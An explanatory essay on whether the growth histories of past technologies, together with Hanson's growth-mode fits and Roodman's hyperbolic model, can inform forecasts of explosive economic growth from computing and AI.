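# Whether the growth rates of past technologies can inform forecasts of economic acceleration from computing

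## Growth rates, doubling times and the question

Economic growth is the yearly percentage increase in the value of the goods and services people produce, adjusted for inflation. World growth has stayed at a few per cent a year for decades. Over the same period, the price of a given amount of computing fell by tens of per cent a year and computers spread into nearly every kind of work, but growth in the countries that use them most did not speed up to match. US income per head, for example, has kept growing at roughly 2% a year.

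Forecasters draw opposite conclusions from this record. Some expect computing, including artificial intelligence (AI), to keep contributing to slow and steady growth. Others look further back, to the millennia when the world economy grew far more slowly than it does now, and conclude that growth rates have changed before and may change again. They disagree partly about technology and partly because they measure different things over different periods.

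### Growth rates and doubling times

An economy that grows at a rate g multiplies its output by (1 + g) every year. Its doubling time is the number of years T for which (1 + g)^T = 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 2% annual growth, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.0198, or 35 years. At 3% it is 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years, and at 30% it is 0.693 / 0.262, or about 2.6 years. A common shortcut is to divide 70 by the percentage rate. This works well at 2% or 3%, but at 30% it gives 2.3 years, which is too short.

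The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world growth at 3.5% for 2025, and in October 2026 it forecast 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). At those rates, the world economy would double in about 20, 23 and 21 years respectively. But we can learn little about technology from a single year's growth rate. In 2026 a war in the Middle East kept oil prices high and held growth down, while investment in AI infrastructure supported it. Growth statistics count that investment as spending on chips and buildings, whether or not the machines later make anyone more productive. According to the IMF, quoted in The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), the world economy "is not simply slowing or accelerating"; growth is moving between countries, depending on how the oil shock and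 the demand for AI equipment affect each.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2021) defines explosive growth as growth of world output above 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. No large economy has come near that rate for long. Chinese output grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, a doubling time of under eight years, while China was catching up with richer countries. Growth of 30% a year would multiply output almost fourteenfold in ten years, an increase that takes nearly ninety years at 3%.

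Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, and its doubling time stays fixed however large the economy becomes. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate itself rises. The table below starts both kinds at 3% a year. In the superexponential case, the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, so an economy twice as large grows about twice as fast. This relationship is an assumption made to keep the arithmetic simple, not an estimate.

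| Size of the economy (start = 1) | Years to reach it, exponential | Years to reach it, superexponential | Annual growth rate by then, superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.4 | 16.9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 46.9 | 25.4 | 12.6% |
| 8 | 70.3 | 29.6 | 26.7% |
| 16 | 93.8 | 31.7 | 60.5% |

The superexponential economy crosses the 30% threshold after about thirty years, and all its later doublings happen within about four years after that. Its size at time t is 1 / (1 − rt), with r = ln 1.03, which reaches infinity at t = 1/r, or 33.8 years. Mathematicians call such a path hyperbolic. No real economy could follow it to the end, but Davidson replies that every growth model applies only within limits and may still be informative before it reaches them. Superexponential growth need not be hyperbolic. If the rate rose by three percentage points with each doubling (3%, 6%, 9% and so on), growth would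 keep speeding up, but the economy would not become infinite at any date.

### Which growth?

Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It can grow because each person produces more or because there are more people. GWP per head removes the effect of population. If GWP grows by 3% and population by 1%, GWP per head grows by about 2%. The world growth rate also depends a little on how statisticians weight each country. The IMF's headline rate values each country's output by what its money buys at home, which gives poorer countries a larger share. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) also gives figures at market exchange rates.

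GWP per head still mixes two processes. Poor countries can grow by copying machines and methods already in use elsewhere, but the most productive countries need new ones. Output per head in these leading countries is called frontier output per head, and economists usually use the United States to represent it. Davidson notes that many economists split GWP growth into frontier growth, catch-up growth and population growth. Frontier growth is the better measure of whether computers have quickened the pace of new technology, since world averages can rise for decades through copying alone.

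Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is a narrower measure still, the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains. Suppose that output grows by 3% a year, hours worked by 1% and the stock of capital by 4%, and that a third of all income goes to the owners of capital. Economists weight the growth of each input by its share of income, so labour accounts for 2/3 × 1 = 0.67 percentage points of growth and capital for 1/3 × 4 = 1.33 points, which leaves 1 point for TFP. Labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, grows by 2% in the same economy. It can rise even when TFP does not, for example when a firm adds to its capital by buying more computers of a kind it already owns.

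These distinctions matter because the rival forecasts rest on different series, both of which can be accurate. People who expect steady growth cite frontier output per head since about 1900, while those who expect acceleration mostly cite GWP over the last ten thousand years, when much of the growth came from rising population.

### Level effects and growth effects

A new technology can raise output once, or it can raise the rate at which output grows. For example, an economy might have output per hour of 100, growing by 2% a year, when an invention arrives that makes every workplace that adopts it 10% more productive. If adoption takes ten years, growth rises to about 3% for that decade and then returns to 2%. Output per hour reaches 134 after ten years instead of 122, and 296 after fifty years instead of 269. This is a level effect, because output per hour stays 10% higher than it would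 have been without the invention.

If the invention instead has a growth effect, it permanently raises the growth rate from 2% to 3%. Output per hour is again 134 after ten years, but 438 after fifty. A statistician with only the first decade of data could not tell the two economies apart, so it is very difficult to infer a technology's long-run effect from its early years.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb as their example of a level effect. Better lighting made work safer and faster, but the extra growth ended once all workplaces had installed it. The electric dynamo raised growth for longer because it led to further inventions. Factories could drive machines with separate motors instead of a system of belts, which led firms to redesign the factory itself. Each follow-on invention raised growth temporarily, and these effects overlapped.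 With solid-state electronics, the core technology also kept improving, which kept raising the level of productivity within reach. The compound microscope made research more efficient, and Baily and colleagues credit inventions of this kind with a sustained rise in growth.

Over a long period, a series of overlapping level effects looks like steady growth, and the 2% trend at the frontier may consist almost entirely of such effects. If so, even a very important new technology could leave the trend unchanged, because its effects would replace those of older technologies that had faded. Baily and colleagues allow for this. They find that generative AI has the features of both the dynamo and the microscope, but say it may prove no more important than earlier information technology, whose effects the historical trend already includes.

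### Three expectations for the next doubling

If the old trend continues, the world economy will take 20 to 25 years to double again, as it did last time. Davidson calls this the standard story. He includes in it a rise in growth to 4% a year, which would cut the doubling time to about 18 years, and a marked slowdown as population growth falls. In a shorter summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) assigns a probability of at least 25% to the world economy doubling only about every fifty years by 2100, and at least 10% to explosive growth this century.

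The economist Robin Hanson expects growth to jump to a much faster constant rate. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* he argued that human-level machine intelligence could set off a change more dramatic than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Econlib (2008) quotes his calculation that, if the next change resembled the past two, growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, and an economy that now doubles in about fifteen years would double in a week to a month. (Dividing fifteen years by those factors actually gives three weeks to three months, and a fifteen-year doubling time means growth of 4.7% a year, faster than any of the IMF's recent figures.) On this view, the length of the next doubling depends almost entirely on when the jump comes. If it came ten years from now, the economy would be about a third larger than today. Once the new rate took hold, the rest of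 the doubling would take weeks, and later doublings would all take about the same time as each other.

If growth keeps accelerating, with no single jump, each doubling will be shorter than the one before. In the table's example, the next doubling takes 17 years and the one after it takes eight and a half. Davidson finds this pattern in estimates of past GWP. Annual growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If the pattern continued, growth would rise tenfold again, to 30% a year, within decades.

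The three expectations are hard to tell apart at first. In the table's accelerating economy, growth rises from 3.0% to 3.5% over the first five years. World growth moved by nearly as much, in the opposite direction, between 2025 and the IMF's forecast for 2026. On the raw data alone, Davidson would put some weight on both steady and accelerating growth. He leans towards steady growth for the near future, because the data behind it are recent and better, and gives accelerating growth more weight the further ahead he looks. That seems a reasonable place to start, though it leaves open how much weight each should get.

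### The outside view and the choice of comparison cases

One way to settle the weights is to take the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases and ignoring the particulars of the present one. This works well for project schedules. *The Outside View isn't magic* explains that people underestimate how long their own projects will take, partly because they leave things out and partly because they are optimistic, and that looking at how long similar projects took corrects for both. Similar projects are easy to find, but it is much less obvious which cases are similar to computing.

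In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, called the resulting quarrel “reference class tennis”. One of his examples is the prospect of machines rapidly surpassing human intelligence. A critic had grouped this idea with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which allegedly had a success rate of 0%. Hanson grouped it with the events that had started a faster mode of growth, and counted perhaps four: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Both took the outside view, but they reached opposite answers because they chose different reference classes.

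The widest reference class for computing is all inventions. Almost none of them changed the long-run growth rate by itself, so a forecaster who uses this class will expect computing, at most, to raise the level of output without changing its long-run growth rate.

General-purpose technologies are a narrower class: they are used across industries, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Baily and colleagues list sixteen, from the domestication of plants to the internet. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, finds that steam, electricity and information technology all had large effects on productivity, after a lag that was long for steam and electricity. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) groups AI with these technologies and also predicts that its full effect will take time, because economies have to reorganise around them. A forecast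 based on this class would be a large but slow gain. The class gives little reason to expect a much higher growth rate, since six of the sixteen technologies made their first impact after 1900 (electricity, motor vehicles, mass production, lean production, computers and the internet) and frontier growth stayed near 2% throughout.

The smallest class consists of economic revolutions, the arrivals of farming and of industry. Growth rose many times over after each, so a forecaster who puts computing in this class will take a jump in growth seriously. Hanson adds in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that each transition took less time than the economy had previously taken to double, so a world economy that doubles every two decades might complete another transition in only a few years. But the sample is tiny, and Holtz objects in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies* that two transitions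 in all of human history are no basis for assuming a regular series of them. Ege Erdil, a researcher who replied to him, agrees but adds that forecasters can't assume the present growth rate will last forever either, and that any forecast needs a model of how often such changes happen.

The classes also overlap. Domesticated plants and the steam engine are both on the list of general-purpose technologies and were central to the farming and industrial revolutions, so being on the list does not rule out a jump. Writers also use the same terms differently. The IMF article counts steam, electricity and information technology as three industrial revolutions, where Hanson counts one. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that some writers use "transformative AI" for change on the scale of electricity and others for something more drastic.

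In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) argues that AI is already emerging as a general-purpose technology, with the gradual effects that usually follow, and that it could also become a revolutionary one, whose closest precedents would be the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Computers so far fit the general-purpose class well. In Davidson's account, whether later computers belong with farming and industry depends on whether machines come to replace human workers across most of the economy, including in research. Past cases cannot establish whether that will happen, because it depends on the particulars of the technology.

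## World output as a sequence of growth modes

The case for a sudden jump in growth rests largely on one working paper, Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which he revised several times up to December 2000. Hanson describes economic history as a few growth modes (long periods in which world output grew at a roughly constant rate) separated by shorter transitions to faster growth. He asks what another transition would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. Nobody recorded world output for most of this history, so the argument depends on economists' reconstructions.

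### How De Long estimated ancient output

Hanson took most of his figures from the economic historian Brad De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), which multiplies estimated population by estimated income per head. The population figures came from the economist Michael Kremer, whose series has about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 900 million in 1800.

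Income per head was harder to estimate. Angus Maddison, another economic historian, had estimated it from 1820 onwards. De Long noticed that between 1820 and the Second World War, world population grew faster when income was higher. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with an extra $1,165 of income per head, in 1990 dollars, and the relationship explained 84% of the variation. If people in earlier times lived near subsistence and raised more children when they had more to eat, as Thomas Malthus believed, the same relationship should hold further back, and population growth can be used to estimate income.

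For example, in Kremer's estimates, population doubles from 7 million to 14 million between 4000 and 3000 BC, or about 0.07% growth a year. Multiplying 0.07 by $1,165 gives about $80. De Long's income figure is about $340 for periods when population hardly grew, so the estimate for 3000 BC should be about $420, which matches his table. Because ancient incomes vary so little under this method, Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory* describes output growth before 1800 as mostly population growth.

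In a reprint with a longer argument, Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present [1998]* (2014), De Long admitted that "we can make data up out of thin air" by drawing inferences from slow population growth. Well-fed people can double their numbers every generation, but world population grew by only 0.07% a year between 5000 BC and 1345, so food must have been scarce. Skeletons also show that adult men in preindustrial times averaged about 63 inches in height, compared with 69 today. This is good evidence that people were poor, but it can't confirm any particular dollar figure.

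De Long also reckoned that three-quarters of today's spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied the rise in income since 1800 by four, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. This factor raises the growth in his world output between 1800 and 2000 from 59-fold to 234-fold and shortens the average doubling time from 34 years to 25. Hanson used the series with this factor. The series is hard to check against others. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found only two attempts to estimate long-run world growth that came close to best practice, De Long's and the one Maddison began.

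Hanson changed only De Long's three earliest population figures, which were speculations from 1960. He replaced them with two newer estimates, ten thousand people in 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. The resulting series has 54 data points covering two million years.

### Two ways to combine exponentials

Hanson's first model adds four exponential terms:

Y(t) = A₁ · 2^(t/T₁) + A₂ · 2^(t/T₂) + A₃ · 2^(t/T₃) + A₄ · 2^(t/T₄)

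Y is world output, t is time in years, each A sets the size of a term, and each T is that term's doubling time. Total output grows at the average of the four terms' growth rates, weighted by each term's share of output. A fast-growing term therefore has almost no effect on the overall growth rate while it is small, but comes to dominate it as the term's share increases.

His second model uses three terms and a more flexible way of joining them, called a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. Economists normally use it to describe how readily one input can replace another. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, the combined output is

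C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a = 1 this is the plain sum. The growth rate of C is again a weighted average of the two growth rates, but the weight on the new mode is now yᵃ / (xᵃ + yᵃ). A large a makes the economy switch quickly to the new mode, while a small a spreads the switch over a long time. Hanson first combined hunting with farming, and then combined the result with industry. The May 2000 version gives these results:

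| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Largest term from | Doubling time, CES | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | (none) | (none) |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson could not find a natural meaning for the 58-year term, which seemed to be there only because the shift from farming to industry was slower than a simple sum allows. The CES model fits this slow shift with a = 0.094, compared with 2.4 for the shift from hunting to farming. With these values, the weight on farming takes about 1,200 years to rise from 10% to 50%, which is not much more than one doubling time for farming. The same rise for industry takes about 210 years, which is more than thirty of industry's doubling times.

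Hanson interprets this to mean that farming replaced hunting, since both needed the same land and labour, while industry complemented farming. By economists' usual definition, industry would also be a substitute, because its elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *a*), is about 1.1 and anything above one counts as a substitute. It is safer to treat *a* only as a measure of how fast the switch happened.

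Both models fit well, with an average error of 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the CES version, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. These errors most likely refer to the logarithm of output, because De Long's output falls by 19% between 1100 and 1300 and then nearly doubles by 1500, and no smooth curve could stay within 2% of that. The comparison favors the growth modes because each of Hanson's models has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has two or three. David Roodman, who later built a statistical model of the same history, complained in a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that Hanson, like nearly everyone else in this literature, had no systematic measure of how good a fit was.

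### Extrapolating to the next mode

In his forecast, Hanson assumed that the next mode would speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones did. In the CES fit, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry, so growth became 246 times as fast with farming and another 144 times as fast with industry. For a third ratio, Hanson compared hunting with the mode before it, which he took to be the growth of animal brains. The largest animal brain doubled in size about every 34 million years, so hunting was about 150 times as fast. Dividing 6.3 years, or 329 weeks, by each of these ratios gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.3 and about 2.2 weeks for the next mode, a result Hanson called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

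The precision is partly an illusion, because brain size is not economic output. Hanson built the 34-million-year figure from fossils. Since the Cambrian explosion 550 million years ago, the mass of the largest animal doubled every 70 million years, and brain volume relative to body volume to the power 2/3 doubled every 50 million years. Adding the growth rates, in doublings per million years, gives 1/50 + (2/3) × (1/70), which is about 1/34. Hanson notes in his table that this is not obviously growth in world product. In an abstract he posted in April 2000 in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) claims the hundredfold pattern only "if we count" brains as an earlier mode, and excluding them leaves two ratios.

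The pattern also depends on which ancient population figures Hanson used. *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Finney 2000), a reply on the same mailing list by the programmer Hal Finney, quotes the tables of a March 2000 draft. That draft still used De Long's oldest figures, and its CES fit had two prehistoric modes, with doubling times of 1,367,000 and 130,000 years. The step between them was only about tenfold. When Hanson replaced the old figures, the two modes became one and the step disappeared. The newer population estimates may well be better, but a regularity that depends on two data points is weak support for a forecast.

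Hanson's estimate of the next doubling time also changed. In his first announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), he put it between one month and four years. By May 2000 his estimate was a matter of weeks. In the last version, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000), he was more cautious about whether a new mode would come. He wrote that the record "weakly suggests" one, whereas in the May version he had called the conclusion "hard to escape". Yet in the abstract of the last version he expected an even shorter doubling time, "measured in days, not years".

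Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* traces the speed-up factors in Robin Hanson's later forecast to agriculture (250) and the Industrial Revolution (60). Dividing the farming era's doubling time of 909 years by the 15 years in which the economy was actually doubling, instead of by the fitted 6.3 years, gives a factor of 60. Hanson may also have mixed the two figures when he forecast a doubling time of a week to a month, since dividing 6.3 years by 60 and by 250 gives 5.5 and 1.3 weeks.

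With any of these numbers, people would have little warning. Hanson worked through a case in which the next mode starts to show in 2041. That year the growth rate is 6% higher than before, for example 4.24% instead of 4%, which nobody could distinguish from an ordinary good year. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

### The fits against growth since 2000

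A mode that doubles every 6.3 years grows by 11.6% a year, which is faster than the world economy has ever grown. In the CES fit, the economy has not reached that rate because it is still in the middle of a long transition, and industry overtook the old mode only in 2020. The fitted values imply world growth of about 5.1% in 2000 and 5.7% in 2020, and a 2.7-fold increase in output between 2000 and 2019.

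*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports that world output in fact doubled, which is growth of 3.7% a year. Official figures leave out most of De Long's allowance for new goods, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year, so a fairer figure is about 4.4%, or growth by a factor of 2.3. This is still well short of the model's prediction. The model also gets the direction of change wrong. The CES fit has the doubling time falling throughout, to less than 13 years by 2020, but the doubling times listed in *Hyperbolic growth*, from a De Long series without the allowance, rose from 15 years for the doubling that ended in 1975 to 20 for the one that ended in 1995, and to more than 20 since then. The IMF's recent figures do not narrow the gap.

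Hanson made his forecast by dividing 6.3 years, rather than the observed doubling time, by his ratios. In the CES model, growth during the transition follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 11.6% a year, the rate at which output doubles every 6.3 years. All of Hanson's data came from the lower half of the curve, where it is hard to tell how high the ceiling is. Even if the fit were right, growth would not pass 10% until about 2200.

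Hanson tested both models by refitting them to data up to 1900 only. The CES version gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, which suggests the estimate does not depend heavily on twentieth-century data. But it moved industry's dominance later, to 2060, and predicted that output would grow 22-fold during the twentieth century, whereas De Long's figures show 37-fold growth. The plain sum predicted 35-fold growth. The sum has also done better since 2000, predicting growth by a factor of about 2.4, against the adjusted 2.3.

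The model Hanson liked less has the better record, but its forecast is much vaguer. Its possible doubling times for the next mode are 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. A four-year doubling time means growth of 19% a year, which would be remarkably fast but is below Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. However, the two longest times come from the unnamed 58-year term, which Hanson thought was an artefact. Without that term, the ratio between the doubling times of farming and industry is 57, which gives a next doubling time of about three months.

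Hanson's estimates of when the next mode would arrive were even less precise. He counted 8.9 doublings of world output during the hunting mode and 7.6 during farming. If industry had ended after the same number of doublings, the next mode would have begun in 1996 or 1976. Both dates had passed when he wrote, so they are not failed predictions, but they do mean that industry had already gone through more doublings than hunting or farming, with 9.2 by 2000 and more than ten by now. Using the sixteen doublings of brain size moves the date to 2072, and counting the doublings of each term separately, rather than those of total output, gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. With so many ways to count, at least one was almost certain to give a date in this century.

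In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson also looks for tests in the distant past. He says his model predicts one smooth forager mode, with growth gradually accelerating from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed 5,000 years ago. Many archaeologists had believed in a sudden revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago. Hanson cites newer finds against this view, including evidence that hunters made stone-pointed spears 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they are harder to reconcile with his own CES fit, in which farming doubles the old growth rate only about 3,000 years before it becomes dominant. A slow build-up over 95,000 years would be a different kind of transition.

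### Why most fast sectors do not start a new mode

Many things grow faster than the economy at any given time. Hanson argues that such processes almost always slow down, because the size of the whole economy comes to limit them. Very rarely, a fast process changes the economy so thoroughly that total growth speeds up to match it. Hanson noted that computer hardware had been improving with a doubling time of one to two years for decades, and found this "at least suggestive" of a faster mode. By his argument, however, such a sector usually slows to the economy's pace.

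Hanson looked for the process that had sped up growth in the Industrial Revolution by searching for something that already grew at industrial speed before industry dominated the economy. His best candidate was science. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every fifteen years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. Narrower measures grew more slowly (important discoveries doubled every twenty years) and broader ones faster (American engineers doubled every ten). Hanson says the match in growth rates is only weak evidence, and he chose science with hindsight. Someone in 1750 would have had no obvious reason to pick journals over anything else growing quickly.

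Roodman has a more basic complaint about the formula. Taken literally, a sum of exponentials means that "the seeds of every economic revolution" were already present two million years ago. The arithmetic is odd even over shorter periods. An industrial term that doubles every fifteen years would, in 10,000 BC, have been about 10^−239 of its size in 1903, far less than the output of a single person. Hanson offers a more sensible reading, in which a new mode cannot start until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. A variation is that a bigger economy gets more chances to discover one. Either version would explain why transitions come after a similar amount of growth, but neither says what the next threshold is or whether there is one. (Hanson explored machines that replace workers in a separate growth model.)

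### Two or three transitions

Critics most often object that two transitions are too small a sample. Holtz also suspects that people call these events phase shifts partly to persuade themselves that a simple law governs them, and he doubts that a function with a few parameters could describe the series. Hanson can enlarge the sample only by including biology. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* he goes back to genomes, which doubled about every half billion years. But animal brains, which doubled every 34 million years, grew only about fifteen times as fast, so the extra case breaks the hundredfold pattern.

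Erdil's reply is still the best one, that any forecast needs a model of how often such changes happen. We can estimate roughly how much we can learn from two transitions by assuming that each doubling of output has the same unknown chance of ending the current mode. Hunting, farming and industry have together lasted about 27 doublings (8.9 + 7.6 + about 10.5), and two of the three modes have ended, which suggests a chance of about 7% per doubling.

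Because only two growth modes have ended, the true rate of transition could be anywhere from about 1% to 18% per doubling. Averaging over this uncertainty with a standard neutral prior gives a chance of 1 − (27 / (27 + n))² that a transition occurs within the next n doublings. For five doublings, which take about a century at the present growth rate, the chance is 29%. The low end of the range would give about 6% and the high end nearly 60%.

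These figures are rough, and they can't be used to estimate how fast the next mode would be. They are still enough to answer the strongest version of the objection, because a small sample leaves the probability very uncertain but doesn't make it negligible. They also suggest a longer wait than Hanson expected, since the chance of a transition reaches 50% only after about eleven more doublings, or more than two centuries. The calculation assumes that history is divided into modes, and there were no separate transitions to count if growth has instead been accelerating along a single noisy curve.

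## World output as a single accelerating curve

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a simple case for a single curve in *Hyperbolic growth*. He lists how long world output took to double, starting from the year 0. Successive doublings took 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, which correspond to growth rates from 0.07% to 4.7% a year. Doublings have taken longer since 1975.

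Christiano suggests measuring history in doublings of world output instead of years. On that scale, about half of history falls within the accelerations around farming and industry, so rapid acceleration looks fairly common. He thinks "the smart money is on acceleration eventually continuing", and he sketches future doublings of 10, 5, 2 and 1 years. He has little idea whether they would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. A 2025 start already looks doubtful, because doubling output in the following ten years would need growth of 7.2% a year, about twice the present rate.

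AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* plots the doubling time in De Long's figures against the size of the world economy instead of the date. Growth rates rise roughly in proportion to size, which suggests that an economy's growth rate depends only on how large it already is.

### Growth that depends on size

The rule can be written as

g = s · y^B

where g is the growth rate, y is world output and s is a constant that sets how fast an economy of a given size grows. The exponent B controls how strongly growth responds to size. At B = 0 growth is exponential. At B = 1 it rises in proportion to size, as in the earlier table and, roughly, in the AI Impacts plot.

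Any B above zero sends output to infinity at a finite date. Output rises each year by g · y, which is s · y^(1+B). By the chain rule, the quantity y^(−B) therefore changes each year by

−B · y^(−B−1) · s · y^(1+B) = −B · s

This is a constant, so y^(−B) falls in a straight line. It reaches zero, which means that y reaches infinity, after y^(−B) / (B · s) years. Since s · y^B is the present growth rate g, the time left is

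T = 1 / (B · g)

With growth of 3% and B = 0.55, T is about 61 years. The next three doublings take 19, 13 and 9 years, each about 68% as long as the one before. At the same 3% growth, T is 33 years if B = 1 and 333 years if B = 0.1.

### From population to output

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot used this equation in 1960 to describe world population. As Roodman recounts it, they reasoned that exponential growth needs no contact between people. If two separate towns each grow by 1% a year, so does their combined population. But people compete for land, which slows growth, and copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up. The number of these interactions depends on the size of the population, so the growth rate should too.

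Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the equation to 2,000 years of population estimates. The fit gave a B of about 1 and implied that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They evidently chose the day as a joke, but the formula was a serious description of the past, and for a while it also forecast population well.

With B = 1, population doubles each time the years remaining halve. There were 67 years left in 1960, when the world had 3 billion people, so the formula implies 6 billion in 1993, 12 billion in 2010 and 24 billion in 2018. The actual figures were 5.5, 6.9 and 7.5 billion. According to Coefficient Giving, the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and then fell. Population was still close to the curve in 1993, because a change in a growth rate can take decades to show clearly in the total.

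Michael Kremer gave the curve an economic explanation in 1993. He assumed that each person has some chance of inventing something useful and that everyone can use an idea once it exists, so a larger population produces more ideas. In a world near subsistence, better technology feeds more people, who then produce more ideas. Kremer fitted this model to population estimates from a million years ago to 1960, just before birth rates fell around the world. He got values of B between 1.0 and 1.2, depending on the version.

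Kremer also looked for evidence that did not depend on a single world total. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated several populations, which stayed isolated until European voyages around 1500. If more people meant more ideas, the largest population should have advanced the furthest. As his theory predicts, Europe, Asia and Africa together had the most advanced technology, followed in order by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, while the few people on tiny Flinders Island had died out.

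This is some of the best evidence for the mechanism, because it compares places instead of following a single series over time. But it is a ranking of only five cases, and the larger land masses also had more species to domesticate and more varied climates. Roodman considered fitting his model region by region as an independent test, but decided against it because the series for the Americas is too short and uncertain, and Eurasia is so large that its series nearly duplicates the world's.

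The feedback is strong because ideas multiply the effect of everything else. Coefficient Giving illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If each input grows by the amount of output, all four double. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next round each input grows by 4, from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36, a ninefold increase after the earlier fourfold one. The acceleration would not have continued if technology had grown at a fixed rate regardless of output, as economists' standard models of steady growth assume.

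### Roodman's model and the year 2047

Kremer estimated his equation by adding a random error to each period's growth. Roodman saw a flaw in this. A plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, which changes its later growth, so the errors over a century should not look like enlarged versions of the errors over a decade. He built the shocks into the growth process itself:

dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y) dt + σ · √(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

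The first term is the accelerating growth from the simpler equation. The second allows for a steady loss (or gain) at rate δ, and the third adds a random shock at every instant, whose typical size depends on σ and the size of the economy. Roodman chose the exact form of the shocks partly because it lets him calculate the probability of any later output without simulation. He admits that this restriction may make him misjudge how random history has been.

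Roodman's preferred data run from 10,000 BC to 2019, with one observation per decade after 1950. He estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and his tests firmly reject exponential growth. An eventual explosion is practically certain in the fitted model when it starts from 2019 output, and the median year is 2047.

However, the formula T = 1/(B · g) gives about 2080 for the same B, counting from 2019 at 3% growth. The two dates differ because the formula uses the observed growth rate, while Roodman's model calculates the growth rate from the size of the economy. World output in 2019 was $73,640 billion in 1990 dollars. Raising 73,640 to the power 0.552 gives about 486, and multiplying that by his estimate of s, 0.000147, gives growth of 7.1% a year. Output actually grew by 2.9% that year. Starting from 7.1% growth, the formula puts infinite output 25 years away, in 2044, and the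 model's random shocks slow the typical path by another three years, to 2047.

The 2047 date assumes that the world economy was growing more than twice as fast as it really was. A forecast from this equation should start from actual growth, which puts the date in the 2080s. Roodman's own date has also receded. With data to 2000, his median was 2031, which was 31 years ahead. With data to 2019, it was 2047, or 28 years ahead, so the predicted explosion came only three years closer in 19 years.

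The median date also depends on the data series. Using annual figures after 1950 moves it to 2073, and including rough estimates back to a million BC gives 2060 in one version and 2041 in another. The version that produces 2060 also implies a 98% chance that humanity, starting from its output a million years ago, would never have taken off. Either people were very lucky or one equation cannot describe both the Stone Age and the present. Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BC, partly because language had changed how ideas spread by then.

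Like Davidson, Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the equation no longer applies, because it leaves out something that has become important. This could be the time people need to adopt an invention, which would keep growth very high but finite, or it could be natural resources. When Roodman added a resource that the economy uses up as it grows, his simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He concludes that long-run growth is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and could depart from its recent trend in either direction. The evidence supports this conclusion better than it supports a specific date, which is a much stronger claim.

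### How much of the curve comes from the data

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel found "very little empirical support" for the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a single jump at that time explains the record at least as well. The disagreement is mainly about whether the growth rate kept rising between the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution, as it must have if the curve is smooth but not if there were two separate jumps.

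The evidence for this period is poor. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Published estimates of ancient population rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman points out that this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because later scholars copied or adjusted earlier figures.

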